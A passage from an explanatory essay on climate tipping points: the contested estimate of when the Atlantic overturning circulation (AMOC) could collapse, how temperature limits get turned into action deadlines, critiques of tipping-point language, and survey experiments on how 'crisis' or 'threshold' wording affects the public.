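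### A date for the collapse of the AMOC

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of when the AMOC would tip, probably around the middle of this century. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record for early-warning statistics, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar North Atlantic, where the current delivers heat. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, and treated what was left as an indirect measure of the current's strength.

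They then assumed that the fingerprint X follows the equation for a noisy system near a fold:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

Here λ is the unknown forcing, which is negative now and reaches zero at the fold. The term σdB stands for random disturbances, A sets the time scale and m is the value of X at the fold. The recovery rate in this equation is 2√(A|λ|), which shrinks to nothing as λ approaches zero, and the variance grows in inverse proportion to it. That makes it possible to work backwards. If γ² is the observed variance, then

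A|λ| = (σ²/4γ²)²

so a rising variance reveals how much of the distance to the fold remains. Variance and autocorrelation had both been above the level of natural fluctuations since about 1970. The researchers tracked the remaining distance over time, fitted a straight line and found that it reached zero in 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole equation to the record at once, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109.

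That interval covers uncertainty within the model, but not most of the uncertainty about whether the model is right. It depends on the assumptions that the AMOC has a fold, that the forcing has moved towards it in a straight line since 1924, and that the fingerprint tracks the current. The estimate is very sensitive to how the fingerprint is calculated. Earlier researchers had subtracted the global average only once, and doing so moves the estimate from 2065 to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen defend subtracting it twice because this best matches more direct estimates of the current between 1957 and 2004. They also concede that other mechanisms may be at work and that the collapse could be partial.

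Critics have attacked the method at several points:

- *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) objects that surface temperatures may represent the current poorly, and that any estimate of a tipping date needs many statistical assumptions.
- *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a trial of climate assessment with the help of AI, reports the objection that "red noise", or random variation with a long memory, can produce the same signals in a system that is nowhere near a fold.
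- Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.
- *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that tipped with 50,000 that did not. The standard indicators could not tell them apart 200 years before tipping, and the two groups stayed statistically indistinguishable until shortly before it.

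The AMOC could still be heading for collapse even if these objections are right. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) found that the statistical signals depended on the period analysed, so they proposed a physical indicator, the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. In their model, this reached a minimum before the collapse. They took reconstructions of today's ocean to suggest that the real AMOC is on its way to tipping. They therefore agreed with the Ditlevsens that the AMOC is moving towards collapse, but rejected the kind of statistical evidence the Ditlevsens had used to estimate the date.

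A deeper problem is that there may be no single threshold to find. Kopp and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about where a threshold lies, which research could reduce, from randomness in the system itself, which it could not. They cite Romanou and colleagues (2023), who ran a NASA climate model under a mid-range emissions scenario. Greenhouse gases followed the same path in every run, but the AMOC collapsed in only some of them. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the AMOC may have bifurcations but no threshold that can be defined by external forcing. That may go slightly too far, because a system with a fold bifurcation at an exact level of forcing would also give mixed results if noise tipped some runs early. The difference matters little to a government, because in either case science could offer at most a probability of collapse for a given emissions path.

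The newest studies still reach different conclusions. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, argue that observations and models now agree. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, ran a detailed ocean model in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres northward within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a more gradual northward drift of the real Gulf Stream since 1993. The researchers take this drift as indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening, a more modest claim than saying it is about to tip.

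On the other side, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) tested the common suspicion that climate models look too stable because most leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland. The study added a high but physically plausible flow to the EC-Earth3 model, under an extreme emissions scenario that warmed the planet by about 11 °C by 2300. The AMOC fell from about 17 Sv to 3.5 Sv, compared with 7.5 Sv without the extra meltwater. But the decline stayed in proportion to total emissions, so it was not abrupt, and the AMOC recovered within about 50 years of carbon dioxide returning to its 2015 level.

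This result comes from a single model, and in the CESM runs described earlier the circulation collapsed under a much milder scenario. Mehling and colleagues also warn that strong meltwater combined with moderate warming might be riskier than the case they tested. Even without tipping, where feedback takes over, losing four fifths of the circulation's strength would presumably do much of the damage of a collapse.

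The IPCC's position lies between these studies. According to Mehling and colleagues, none of the latest-generation models that the IPCC assessed in 2021 produced an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel lowered its confidence in this finding from high to medium. Researchers report the panel's verdict differently. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write that the IPCC considers a collapse this century "very unlikely", while Armstrong McKay and colleagues write that it moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

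### Why Arctic summer ice left the list

Lenton and colleagues included Arctic summer sea ice in their 2008 list of climate tipping elements. The ice-albedo feedback amplifies any loss of ice, which made the case seem strong, but stabilizing effects outweigh this feedback because the ocean also loses more heat once the ice has gone.

Observations and models both show Arctic summer sea ice shrinking in proportion to cumulative emissions, so each extra tonne of carbon dioxide removes about as much ice as the one before. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore reclassified summer ice as a "threshold-free feedback". Kopp and colleagues say that researchers now generally do not regard it as a tipping point, although tipping-point reviews often still include it. Some models show winter ice collapsing abruptly, but only at much higher temperatures.

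Although Arctic summer sea ice is no longer on the list, ice-free Septembers are projected in the same assessment to occur occasionally above 1.5 °C of warming, become common beyond 2 °C and be permanent at about 3 °C. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is now classed as an "unlikely" tipping element, and the Indian summer monsoon as an "uncertain" one, because researchers have not found a threshold that warming would cross. The list has lost three of its nine original elements and gained others, such as coral reefs and parts of East Antarctica. Such revisions are appropriate in a young science, but they are a reason not to treat any current list as final.

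### Rising risk without a known temperature or date

More warming makes tipping more likely under every set of estimates above. In their 2025 paper, Ritchie and colleagues used the 2022 ranges to count how many elements would probably tip if warming stabilised at a given level. The count was one to four at 1.5 °C, seven to ten at 2.7 °C (roughly the warming they expected by 2100 under existing commitments), and ten to thirteen near 4 °C. These counts have all the weaknesses of the ranges, and they give a reef the same weight as an ice sheet. But if every range moved up or down by half a degree, the counts would still rise with warming. The climate scientist Pep Canadell argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) that the damage grows in scope and size every year, whatever one decides to call a tipping point.

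There is no comparable agreement on a temperature for most elements, or on a date for any large one. A date is harder to establish because it also requires an emissions forecast and knowledge of how long the system takes to respond. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which the AMOC collapsed up to 1,300 years after crossing its threshold, and assigns low confidence to any estimate of the timing.

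Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the world might avoid tipping any of the elements they studied if warming peaked below 2.5 °C and stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years.

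## How thresholds became deadlines, and the case against overstating them

To turn a temperature limit into a deadline for action, one needs to know how much each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, how much people emit each year, and how quickly they could stop. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have published many such deadlines.

### Turning a temperature into a date

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, by about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt). Emissions are roughly 40 Gt a year. Suppose they stay there until governments begin a phase-out, and then fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years. The phase-out itself emits half of 30 × 40, or 600 Gt, as much as 15 years at the present rate. If the planet has already warmed by 1.4 °C and the limit is T, the time left before the phase-out has to begin is

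years left = 1,000 × (T − 1.4) / (0.45 × 40) − 15

That leaves about 18 years to begin the phase-out for a limit of 2.0 °C, 7 for 1.8 °C and 2 for 1.7 °C. For 1.5 °C, it would have had to begin about nine years ago, around 2017.

This illustration uses round numbers, ignores methane and other gases, and assumes that warming stops when emissions do. That assumption is compatible with Hansen's warming "in the pipeline", because he was holding the influences on the climate constant. If emissions stop altogether, oceans and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which roughly cancels the delayed warming.

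The answer is sensitive to every input. Each tenth of a degree changes it by about five and a half years. The 18 years for 2.0 °C would shrink to 10 if 1,000 Gt caused 0.6 °C of warming, and grow to 35 if it caused 0.3 °C. A 20-year phase-out would add five years.

The temperature T has an agreed value when it is a limit that governments have negotiated, but not when it is a physical threshold. The published range for the West Antarctic ice sheet is 1.0 to 3.0 °C, which puts the last starting date anywhere between the distant past and 74 years from now. Even that date would not be the last chance to save the ice, because a slow system can survive a brief overshoot.

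### A range of last starting dates

In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues made a more careful version of this calculation. They define the point of no return as the first date when starting climate action would be too late to keep warming in 2100 below a target with a chosen probability. They fitted a small model with random fluctuations to simulations from many full climate models and ran it thousands of times.

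In their scenarios, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year until the cuts begin. The share of energy from renewable sources then rises by two percentage points a year (which they call moderate), rises by five points a year (fast), or jumps to 100 per cent at once (the physical extreme). Even the moderate path would be a drastic change, because the share rose by less than half a point in the decade to 2015. The table gives the point of no return for each case, assuming no carbon dioxide is removed from the air.

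| Target and pace of cuts | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 2 °C, fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 2 °C, overnight | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |
| 1.5 °C, moderate | 2022 | 2018 | None | None |
| 1.5 °C, fast | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 |
| 1.5 °C, overnight | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 |

The deadlines for limiting warming to 2 °C range from 2022 to 2056. Much of that range comes from differences in how much risk people will accept and how fast they think society can change, which climate science cannot settle. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century would extend the deadlines by 6 to 10 years.

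The illustrative sum gives about 2045 for 2 °C, midway between the moderate and fast dates at even odds. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences roughly cancel at 2 °C. The carbon budgets in the 2018 study imply more warming per tonne than the sum does, about 0.56 °C per 1,000 Gt, because the model scales up the effect of carbon dioxide to cover other gases. They also imply that the planet would have warmed by only about 1.25 °C by now. These differences do not cancel at 1.5 °C, where the illustrative date of 2017 is five years earlier than the moderate one.

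The dates also depend on the baseline. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century, when the planet was slightly cooler than in 1861–1880, adds 0.13 °C to the total so far. That change alone moves the moderate date for 1.5 °C, at even odds, from 2022 to 2016. Aengenheyster and colleagues also acknowledge that their dates may be a little too late, partly because the model allows warming to exceed the target before 2100 as long as it comes back down.

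The public heard much less about these conditions. The University of Oxford's article *Governments urged to act by 2035 to keep global warming below 2°C* put a single date from the table in its headline and quoted Henk Dijkstra, one of the researchers, on "strict deadlines". In Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action* (2018), Dijkstra said he hoped that "having a deadline" might stimulate a sense of urgency among politicians. The paper had concluded that the point of no return for 2 °C was "still relatively far away", though it also called for decisive action.

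### Twelve years, and other dates

Less than six weeks later, in October 2018, the IPCC published its special report on 1.5 °C. In the pathways that kept warming to that level with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Newspapers subtracted 2018 from 2030 and reported that the world had twelve years left. Campaigners shortened this to "twelve years to save the planet".

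In the IPCC's pathways to 1.5 °C, emissions had already fallen by nearly half by 2030. The slogan understated the urgency of meeting that target, because anyone who read 2030 as the date to start cutting emissions would have started far too late. It also exaggerated the consequences of missing the target by letting people read 2030 as the date of the catastrophe. The report had not found that the planet would be lost at 1.5 °C.

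Asayama, Hulme and others objected in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that the report had opened the way for this rhetoric, and argued that the IPCC should openly challenge the deadline's credibility. Their complaint is partly about responsibility, since people cited the IPCC as the authority for a slogan it had not written.

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to 1970, of which 48 had expired by the end of 2020. That is a poor record for predictions of catastrophe. Deadlines for starting action are harder to judge because nothing visible happens when they pass. Missing one only rules out an option, and people can usually keep the same target by assuming faster cuts, accepting more risk or counting on future removal of carbon dioxide.

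The ten-year deadline Hansen set in 2005, for example, assumed a wave of new coal plants. His limit was roughly 1.7 °C of total warming. In the illustrative calculation, a phase-out that began in 2015 could have taken 55 years and still met that limit. So whether his deadline was right depends largely on how long one expects new coal plants to run.

Deadlines for the same target can also move even when nobody has made a mistake. In 2013 the climate scientist Thomas Stocker calculated that 2 °C would become unachievable after 2017 if emissions could fall by no more than 5 per cent a year. Aengenheyster and colleagues, who report his result, put the date at 2035 or later for a two-thirds chance of meeting the target. Part of the gap comes from how emissions are assumed to fall. A steady fall of 5 per cent a year emits as much carbon dioxide as about 20 more years at the starting rate, whereas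 their fast path emits about seven years' worth. A newspaper reader who saw only the two dates could reasonably conclude that scientists had postponed the deadline once it passed.

### Which objections have evidence behind them

The fullest criticism of tipping-point language comes from Kopp and colleagues, a group of climate and social scientists that includes Chris Russill, the historian of the phrase. They judge it by its consequences: whether it helps knowledge accumulate, and whether it supports action that fits the science. Some of their objections are about usage, and anyone can check them by reading what researchers and journalists have written. Others are about effects on people, and the group describes several of these as "testable hypotheses":

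- Talk of climate tipping points promotes fear and "doomism", the belief that it is too late to act.
- It fits poorly with the conditions under which governments change policy.
- Applied to society, it encourages overly simple theories of how change happens.
- The phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" reflects real confusion among the public, and scientists may lose credibility if the world passes 1.5 °C and no obvious tipping follows.

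They want more research on these effects but think the existing evidence of confusion justifies changing the language now. Their case for clearer wording is stronger than their case that the old wording has done harm.

### The loose definition

Kopp and colleagues found at least four uses of "tipping point" in the climate literature. It can mean a threshold in the Earth system, a harmful social breakdown such as conflict or financial collapse, a welcome social change such as the spread of electric cars, or the level at which an existing way of managing a risk stops working, such as when the sea rises higher than a seawall was built to hold back. This last kind of change need not be abrupt or irreversible. They doubt that we can learn much about both the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) and food waste from a single concept.

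Applying the idea of tipping points to society also requires someone to decide which changes are good. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome that many of the negotiators he was trying to influence would have welcomed.

In reply, Lenton told Grist that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term, and could leave readers with the false impression that tipping points do not exist. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton, gave a longer answer in 2026 in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They concede that people often use the term imprecisely and stretch it too far. They propose three properties that a real tipping point must have: feedback that amplifies change, a threshold, and persistence,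 which makes the change hard to reverse. If one of these is weak or absent, the change may be important but is not strictly a tipping point.

The first property comes with a measure, the loop gain g:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx is a small initial change in the system, and each unit of change causes g further units on one trip around the feedback loop. If g is greater than 1, each round adds more than the last, so the change keeps growing. If g is less than 1, each round adds less, and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the initial change.

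One of the group's own examples fails this test. The group describes Arctic sea ice as a feedback loop in which 1 °C of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, which adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. Those figures put g between 0.3 and 0.5, so the loop would multiply the original warming by 1.4 to 2 and then stop. This agrees with the decision to drop summer sea ice from the list of tipping elements. Because the definition can exclude such cases, it is better than the loose usage that Kopp and colleagues criticised.

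Abrams and colleagues also accept that "point" is often the wrong word. The stability of the Amazon forest depends on temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation, so the temperature at which it tips changes with the other three. They keep the word for consistency and because it can suggest a moment in time. Börner and Dijkstra, who have tried to separate thresholds from events, think using "point" for both causes confusion. Writing a few months later, they still found no consensus on a definition.

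"Abrupt" is similarly confusing, because Abrams and colleagues apply it even to the slow collapse of an ice sheet. Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, told the general readers of a Chatham House magazine that tipping points are probably the biggest climate risk because they produce "widespread, abrupt and irreversible damage". Few of those readers would have guessed that "abrupt" could describe a change that takes millennia. A strict definition in a journal cannot prevent this misunderstanding if its authors use the word in its ordinary sense elsewhere.

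### Urgency, and what to do with it

Kopp and colleagues accept that fear of tipping points attracts attention, but they doubt whether that attention achieves anything, because thresholds are uncertain and hard to recognise even while a system is crossing one. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing". He said tipping-point language may have made sense 20 years ago, when the damage from climate change was harder to see, but argued that newspapers now report dangerous effects that are already happening.

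The group proposes a demanding test: anyone who wants to use tipping points in government should be able to name what each public body would do if it knew a threshold was close, and would not do otherwise. Some coastal planners already allow for the rapid collapse of an ice sheet and need no special policy for tipping points. For most other tipping elements, the only responses the group finds are faster emission cuts, which are worth making anyway, and emergency geoengineering.

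Tipping-point researchers think their subject does require a different approach. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* recommends precaution and anticipatory governance, and Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, calls for institutions that deal with climate, biodiversity, land and sea together. Kopp and colleagues reply that planners could achieve many of these aims by preparing for any high-impact outcome of unknown likelihood, whether or not it counts as a tipping point.

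Research on overshoot answers their test better. If a slow system can survive a brief overshoot, as Ritchie and colleagues argue, then the speed of the return matters as well as the height of the peak. The dynamics of tipping therefore give a reason to develop ways of removing carbon dioxide before the world needs them. That reason doesn't depend on anyone believing in a deadline, or even using the phrase "tipping point" in public.

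Uncertainty about thresholds does not weaken the case for cutting emissions. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026) argue in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that it makes precaution essential, because crossing a threshold could commit the planet to further warming. Suppose an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0 °C. Starting from 1.0 °C, each further tenth of a degree adds 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. The expected damage then rises steadily, with no sudden jump at 1.5 °C or anywhere else. On that calculation, believers in tipping points and their critics should want much the same policy.

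### Benchmarks mistaken for thresholds

A policy benchmark is a limit that people have chosen, such as the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C. Concern about tipping points arguably helped produce that limit, but Kopp and colleagues say governments based the Paris limits largely on economic harm and on what seemed important to society, such as protecting vulnerable countries. They think such limits are useful milestones as long as people remember where they came from.

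Manjana Milkoreit's interviews and surveys of participants in the 2017 climate negotiations found that many confused the negotiated limits with tipping points. Milkoreit works on the governance of tipping points and co-wrote the 2026 defence of the concept, so critics and defenders should be able to agree that the problem exists. If people at the negotiations made this mistake, it is probably common elsewhere.

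Elisabeth Gilmore, who led the critique with Kopp, says many people seem to treat 1.5 °C as a threshold after which cutting emissions is no longer worthwhile (Golugula 2024, *Scientists Question the Use of “Tipping Point” Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions*). She thinks the case for rapid cuts grows as the planet warms. A mistaken threshold can also make unwarranted emergency measures look justified.

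Some careful statements still invite the confusion. Before the climate conference of November 2025, the University of Exeter quoted Lenton as saying that overshoot of 1.5 °C "has to be minimised" and that leaders were "approaching a precipice". Both claims are defensible, since a smaller overshoot means less risk, but readers could easily take them together to mean that the precipice is at 1.5 °C.

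### Fatalism and short horizons

Kopp and colleagues fear that people who think a catastrophe is unavoidable will stop trying to limit it and will also neglect adaptation. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) gives a plausible account of how this could happen. Most people are not activists, and when they hear that emissions must fall at a rate that looks impossible, they conclude that nothing they do will matter and uneasily carry on as before. The essay attributes this reaction to language such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2019 statement that the point of no return was "in sight and hurtling toward us".

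This argument comes from an advocacy group, which gives no estimate of how many people react this way. Its scientific premise is better supported. In its latest assessment, the IPCC found no evidence of abrupt change in projections of global temperature for the next century, and judged that the uncertainty from possible tipping in the carbon cycle is very likely smaller than the uncertainty about future human emissions. Particular ice sheets and forests may have thresholds even if the planet as a whole has none beyond which human choices stop mattering.

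The essay also argues that short deadlines discourage long-term work. If the world has "only seven years" to stay below 1.5 °C, then new nuclear plants, low-carbon aircraft and machines that take carbon dioxide from the air look pointless, because none will be ready in time.

The illustrative calculation supports the Breakthrough Institute's argument on this point. In a 30-year phase-out, a third of the cuts fall in the last ten years. Without those cuts, the remaining emissions of about 13 Gt a year would keep warming the planet by about 0.06 °C a decade. It is therefore a mistake to treat the deadline for starting the phase-out as the deadline for finishing it. Even if the phase-out has to start almost at once, technology that matures in the 2040s is part of meeting the target.

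Defenders of the tipping-point framing answer fatalism by arguing that societies can tip too. Lenton points to the rapid uptake of solar power and electric vehicles as changes that could prevent the worst effects of climate change. Kopp and colleagues agree that such examples may show people how quickly things can change, but doubt that a theory borrowed from the study of ice sheets explains them. They prefer the term "leverage points", which directs attention to where an intervention would help.

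### False alarms

The false alarm effect is the loss of trust in later warnings after an earlier one appears not to come true. Kopp and colleagues take the idea from research on weather forecasts and tornado warnings. A tornado warning covers a small area for a short time, and everyone there soon learns whether the tornado came. It may take centuries to learn whether a warning about an ice sheet was right, so people are more likely to judge it by the slogan than by the forecast. The effect could therefore be weaker for climate warnings, because failures are hard to see, or stronger, because a correct warning can look like a failed one.

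Early-warning statistics can cause another kind of false alarm. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, discuss alternative explanations for signals that look like the approach of a threshold. Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren (2026), in a correction to *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*, identify one such case, in which a system's resting state simply moves in proportion to the forcing. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

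dx/dt = 2(F − x)/(1 + x)

The resting state is always x = F, so it rises smoothly with F and has no fold. But the recovery rate near it is 2/(1 + F), which drops from 2 at F = 0 to 0.2 at F = 9. Small random disturbances would then produce about ten times the variance, much as they do near a real threshold, so an analyst who looked only at the variance would wrongly warn of one.

The correction also narrows a dispute, because other researchers agree that false alarms can arise in the case that Rietkerk's group described. The original article had suggested that they denied this, but they had been discussing systems that are linear in a different sense.

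The risk of a false alarm has to be weighed against the risk of failing to warn. When the harm would be severe and irreversible, it can be reasonable to warn at a probability well below one half, though many such warnings will turn out to be wrong. Those warnings lose less public trust if they state the probability from the start. Kopp and colleagues suggest the term "potential surprises", which doesn't specify a date or temperature. Lenton told Grist that, in his experience, "tipping points" helps people understand the risk. A phrase as mild as "potential surprises" may not hold their attention.

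If long-term average warming reaches 1.5 °C within a decade, as expected, researchers could test the hypothesis about lost credibility by surveying the same people before and after. If the hypothesis is right, trust in climate scientists should fall most among those who had believed that 1.5 °C was a tipping point.

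## What tipping-point and emergency language does to audiences

Campaigners who speak of a climate emergency expect stronger language to increase people's concern, support for policy and willingness to act. Their critics expect it to make people give up, which surveys would register as a fall in efficacy, the belief that action can make a difference. Researchers have usually tested these predictions by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same message. They have mostly found small effects or none, which gives little support to either prediction.

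### One word in place of another

In 2019 The Guardian announced that it would use "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" in place of "climate change", which its editor thought sounded "rather passive and gentle", according to USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"*. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) reports one of the first tests of whether such a switch works. More than 2,300 people saw news stories in the form of tweets, each with a headline, a picture and an opening line. The stories used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and covered the effects of climate change, action against it, or both.

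The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, belief in collective action, support for policy or intended political action, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). The subject of the story affected readers more consistently than the term did. But "emergency" made the stories seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did. This slightly supports the critics, although the false alarm hypothesis is about trust in scientists rather than in news stories. Calls for action may also reduce trust somewhat, whatever words they use. *Preregistration*, the plan for a trial of messages about climate scientists, cites a 2020 study in which people trusted the scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy needed to change.

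Goldwert and colleagues repeated the test with ten terms, including "global heating" and "carbon pollution", in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024). They ran two experiments with 6,132 people in total, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. According to The Psychologist, about three quarters of participants said they were willing to act, and the term used made no difference.

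Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) did find a difference in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* They randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms and asked how concerned they were about it. About 70 per cent were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65 per cent about the "crisis" or "emergency", and 48 per cent about "climate justice", according to Canada's National Observer (2024). "Crisis" and "emergency" did not make the problem seem more urgent either. According to the university's press release, the gentler approach "is more effective", but overall support for climate policy was roughly the same whichever term people saw.

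The five-point gap is small compared with the gap between the parties. In the same study, 91 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about "climate change". The five-point gap may also partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. Feldman and Hart varied the term in a story and then measured what people thought about the climate. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues put the term in the question itself, so someone who disliked the phrase "climate emergency" could give a lower answer without being any less worried about warming. The researchers suggest familiarity as an explanation. Close to 90 per cent of people knew "climate change" and only a third knew "climate justice", and people generally reported less concern when they did not know the term. If that is the reason, the disadvantage of "emergency" should shrink as the phrase becomes more common.

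An earlier wording effect did disappear. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?*, found that 60.2 per cent of American Republicans accepted that "climate change" was real, but only 44.0 per cent accepted "global warming". Researchers later repeated the question with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to The Psychologist, 88.8 per cent agreed that the climate was changing and 88.0 per cent that it was warming, and the wording made no difference among conservatives either. A wording effect measured in one year is therefore weak evidence of how people will respond to the same words over the next decade.

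The main evidence that "crisis" can backfire comes from Taiwan. Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions of the Taiwanese*, telephoned 1,892 people in November 2019 and asked them 13 questions, about "climate change" for half the sample and "the climate crisis" for the other half. Across the whole sample, none of the 13 answers differed significantly. The researchers then split people by sex, age, education and worldview (they did not ask about political party) and found several differences:

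- Men reported discussing "the climate crisis" with friends less often than "climate change" (2.32 against 2.50 on the survey's scale), and also discussed it less with their families and informed themselves about it less.
- Women were slightly more willing to reduce their own impact on "the climate crisis" (4.42 against 4.31).
- People with a hierarchical worldview had less faith in collective action when they heard "crisis" (4.18 against 4.33).
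- Individualists also discussed "the crisis" much less with family and friends, but there were only 23 of them in one group and 33 or 34 in the other.
- Fatalists, who might be expected to shrug, worried more about the "crisis" (3.94 against 3.38).

This is thin evidence of a backlash. Hung and Bayrak compared ten subgroups on 13 questions and found eight significant differences. With 130 comparisons, chance alone would produce six or seven at the usual 5 per cent level. Five of the eight concern how often people discuss or read about the subject. Someone who talks about climate change every week may never talk about "the climate crisis", and would then give a lower number without having reacted against anything.

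### Telling people about thresholds

A warning about tipping points can only work on people who understand it, and many Britons had barely heard of them when surveyed. For *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) asked a representative sample of 1,773 Britons which of ten tipping points they had heard of. Loss of Arctic sea ice was the best known, at 58.3 per cent, followed by dieback of the Amazon at 54.1 per cent. Only 19.6 per cent had heard of a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation, and 25.4 per cent had heard of none of the ten. These figures probably overstate awareness, since anyone who has seen a documentary about melting ice could say they had heard of Arctic sea ice loss without having heard of a threshold. Researchers also no longer count the loss of Arctic sea ice as a tipping point, at least in summer.

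*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test in Norway. It counted people as having good knowledge if they knew an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point, and 13 per cent did.

Bellamy then showed respondents a map of the tipping points and their consequences, and asked how effectively humanity would respond. In the table, "Hothouse Earth" means a planet 4 to 5 °C warmer, with seas 10 to 60 metres higher.

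| Humanity's response to | Effective | Ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change in general | 28.8% | 46.1% | 10.7% |
| Climate tipping points | 20.0% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| A Hothouse Earth | 19.9% | 46.6% | 19.5% |

Kopp and colleagues cite this extra doubt in their case against tipping-point language. The doubt is statistically significant, but the table suggests that people become unsure more than they become fatalistic. From the first row to the second, the share who expect an effective response falls by about nine points, while the share who expect an ineffective one rises by only three and the share who don't know rises by five. For a Hothouse Earth, nearly all of the change is in the last column.

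The same people then supported every response Bellamy offered them, from energy efficiency (82.8 per cent) down to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight (56.2 per cent). That does not look like paralysis, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the map raised or lowered their support. Worldview mattered here too. Egalitarians, who tend to worry more about environmental risks, were more likely to expect the thresholds to be crossed and to see them as a serious threat.

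In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment comparing descriptions of climate change as steady and as abrupt. They recruited 398 people in Germany in the summer of 2020 and kept the 381 who passed their attention checks. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read the same basic facts about climate change. One of these also read that warming would continue steadily and saw a line rising at a constant rate. Another also read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, or tipping points, and saw a curve that grew steeper. The third read only the basic facts and saw no graph. The fourth group read nothing.

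People who read the threshold message rated abrupt climate changes as more likely (5.57 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who read about steady warming (4.81), a difference of about half a standard deviation. But they did not see climate change as a greater risk. The average risk score was 5.67 for the threshold message, 5.64 for the steady one and 5.62 for each of the other two groups. People who read about thresholds also did not think the consequences were less controllable, feel worse about them, or have less faith in their own or collective action.

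Formanski and colleagues call this evidence of absence. They calculated that the risk scores were about 80 times as probable if the four groups did not differ as they were under the alternative they tested. This counts against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. The threshold and steady messages each went to fewer than 90 people, so the true difference between their effects could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.3 points. The Norwegian study, by Nadeau and colleagues, found an effect of roughly this size. Information about tipping points raised concern somewhat more than general information about climate change did, though the effects on perceived risk were "very small".

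The German participants could also promise an environmental group part of a €50 voucher if they won it in a lottery. People who saw either graph promised about €7 more than people who had read nothing. This exploratory result only just reached significance, and the amounts promised did not differ significantly between the two graphs. If the graphs did raise donations, the effect came from a definite forecast, with or without a threshold.

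The experiment tested a fairly weak warning, which named no ice sheet or forest and gave no date. It told people that change could be abrupt, but not that it was close. The participants were also mostly young, female and well educated. They were already worried, and someone who starts at 5.6 out of 7 has limited room to become more alarmed.

### Fear, hope and a closer future

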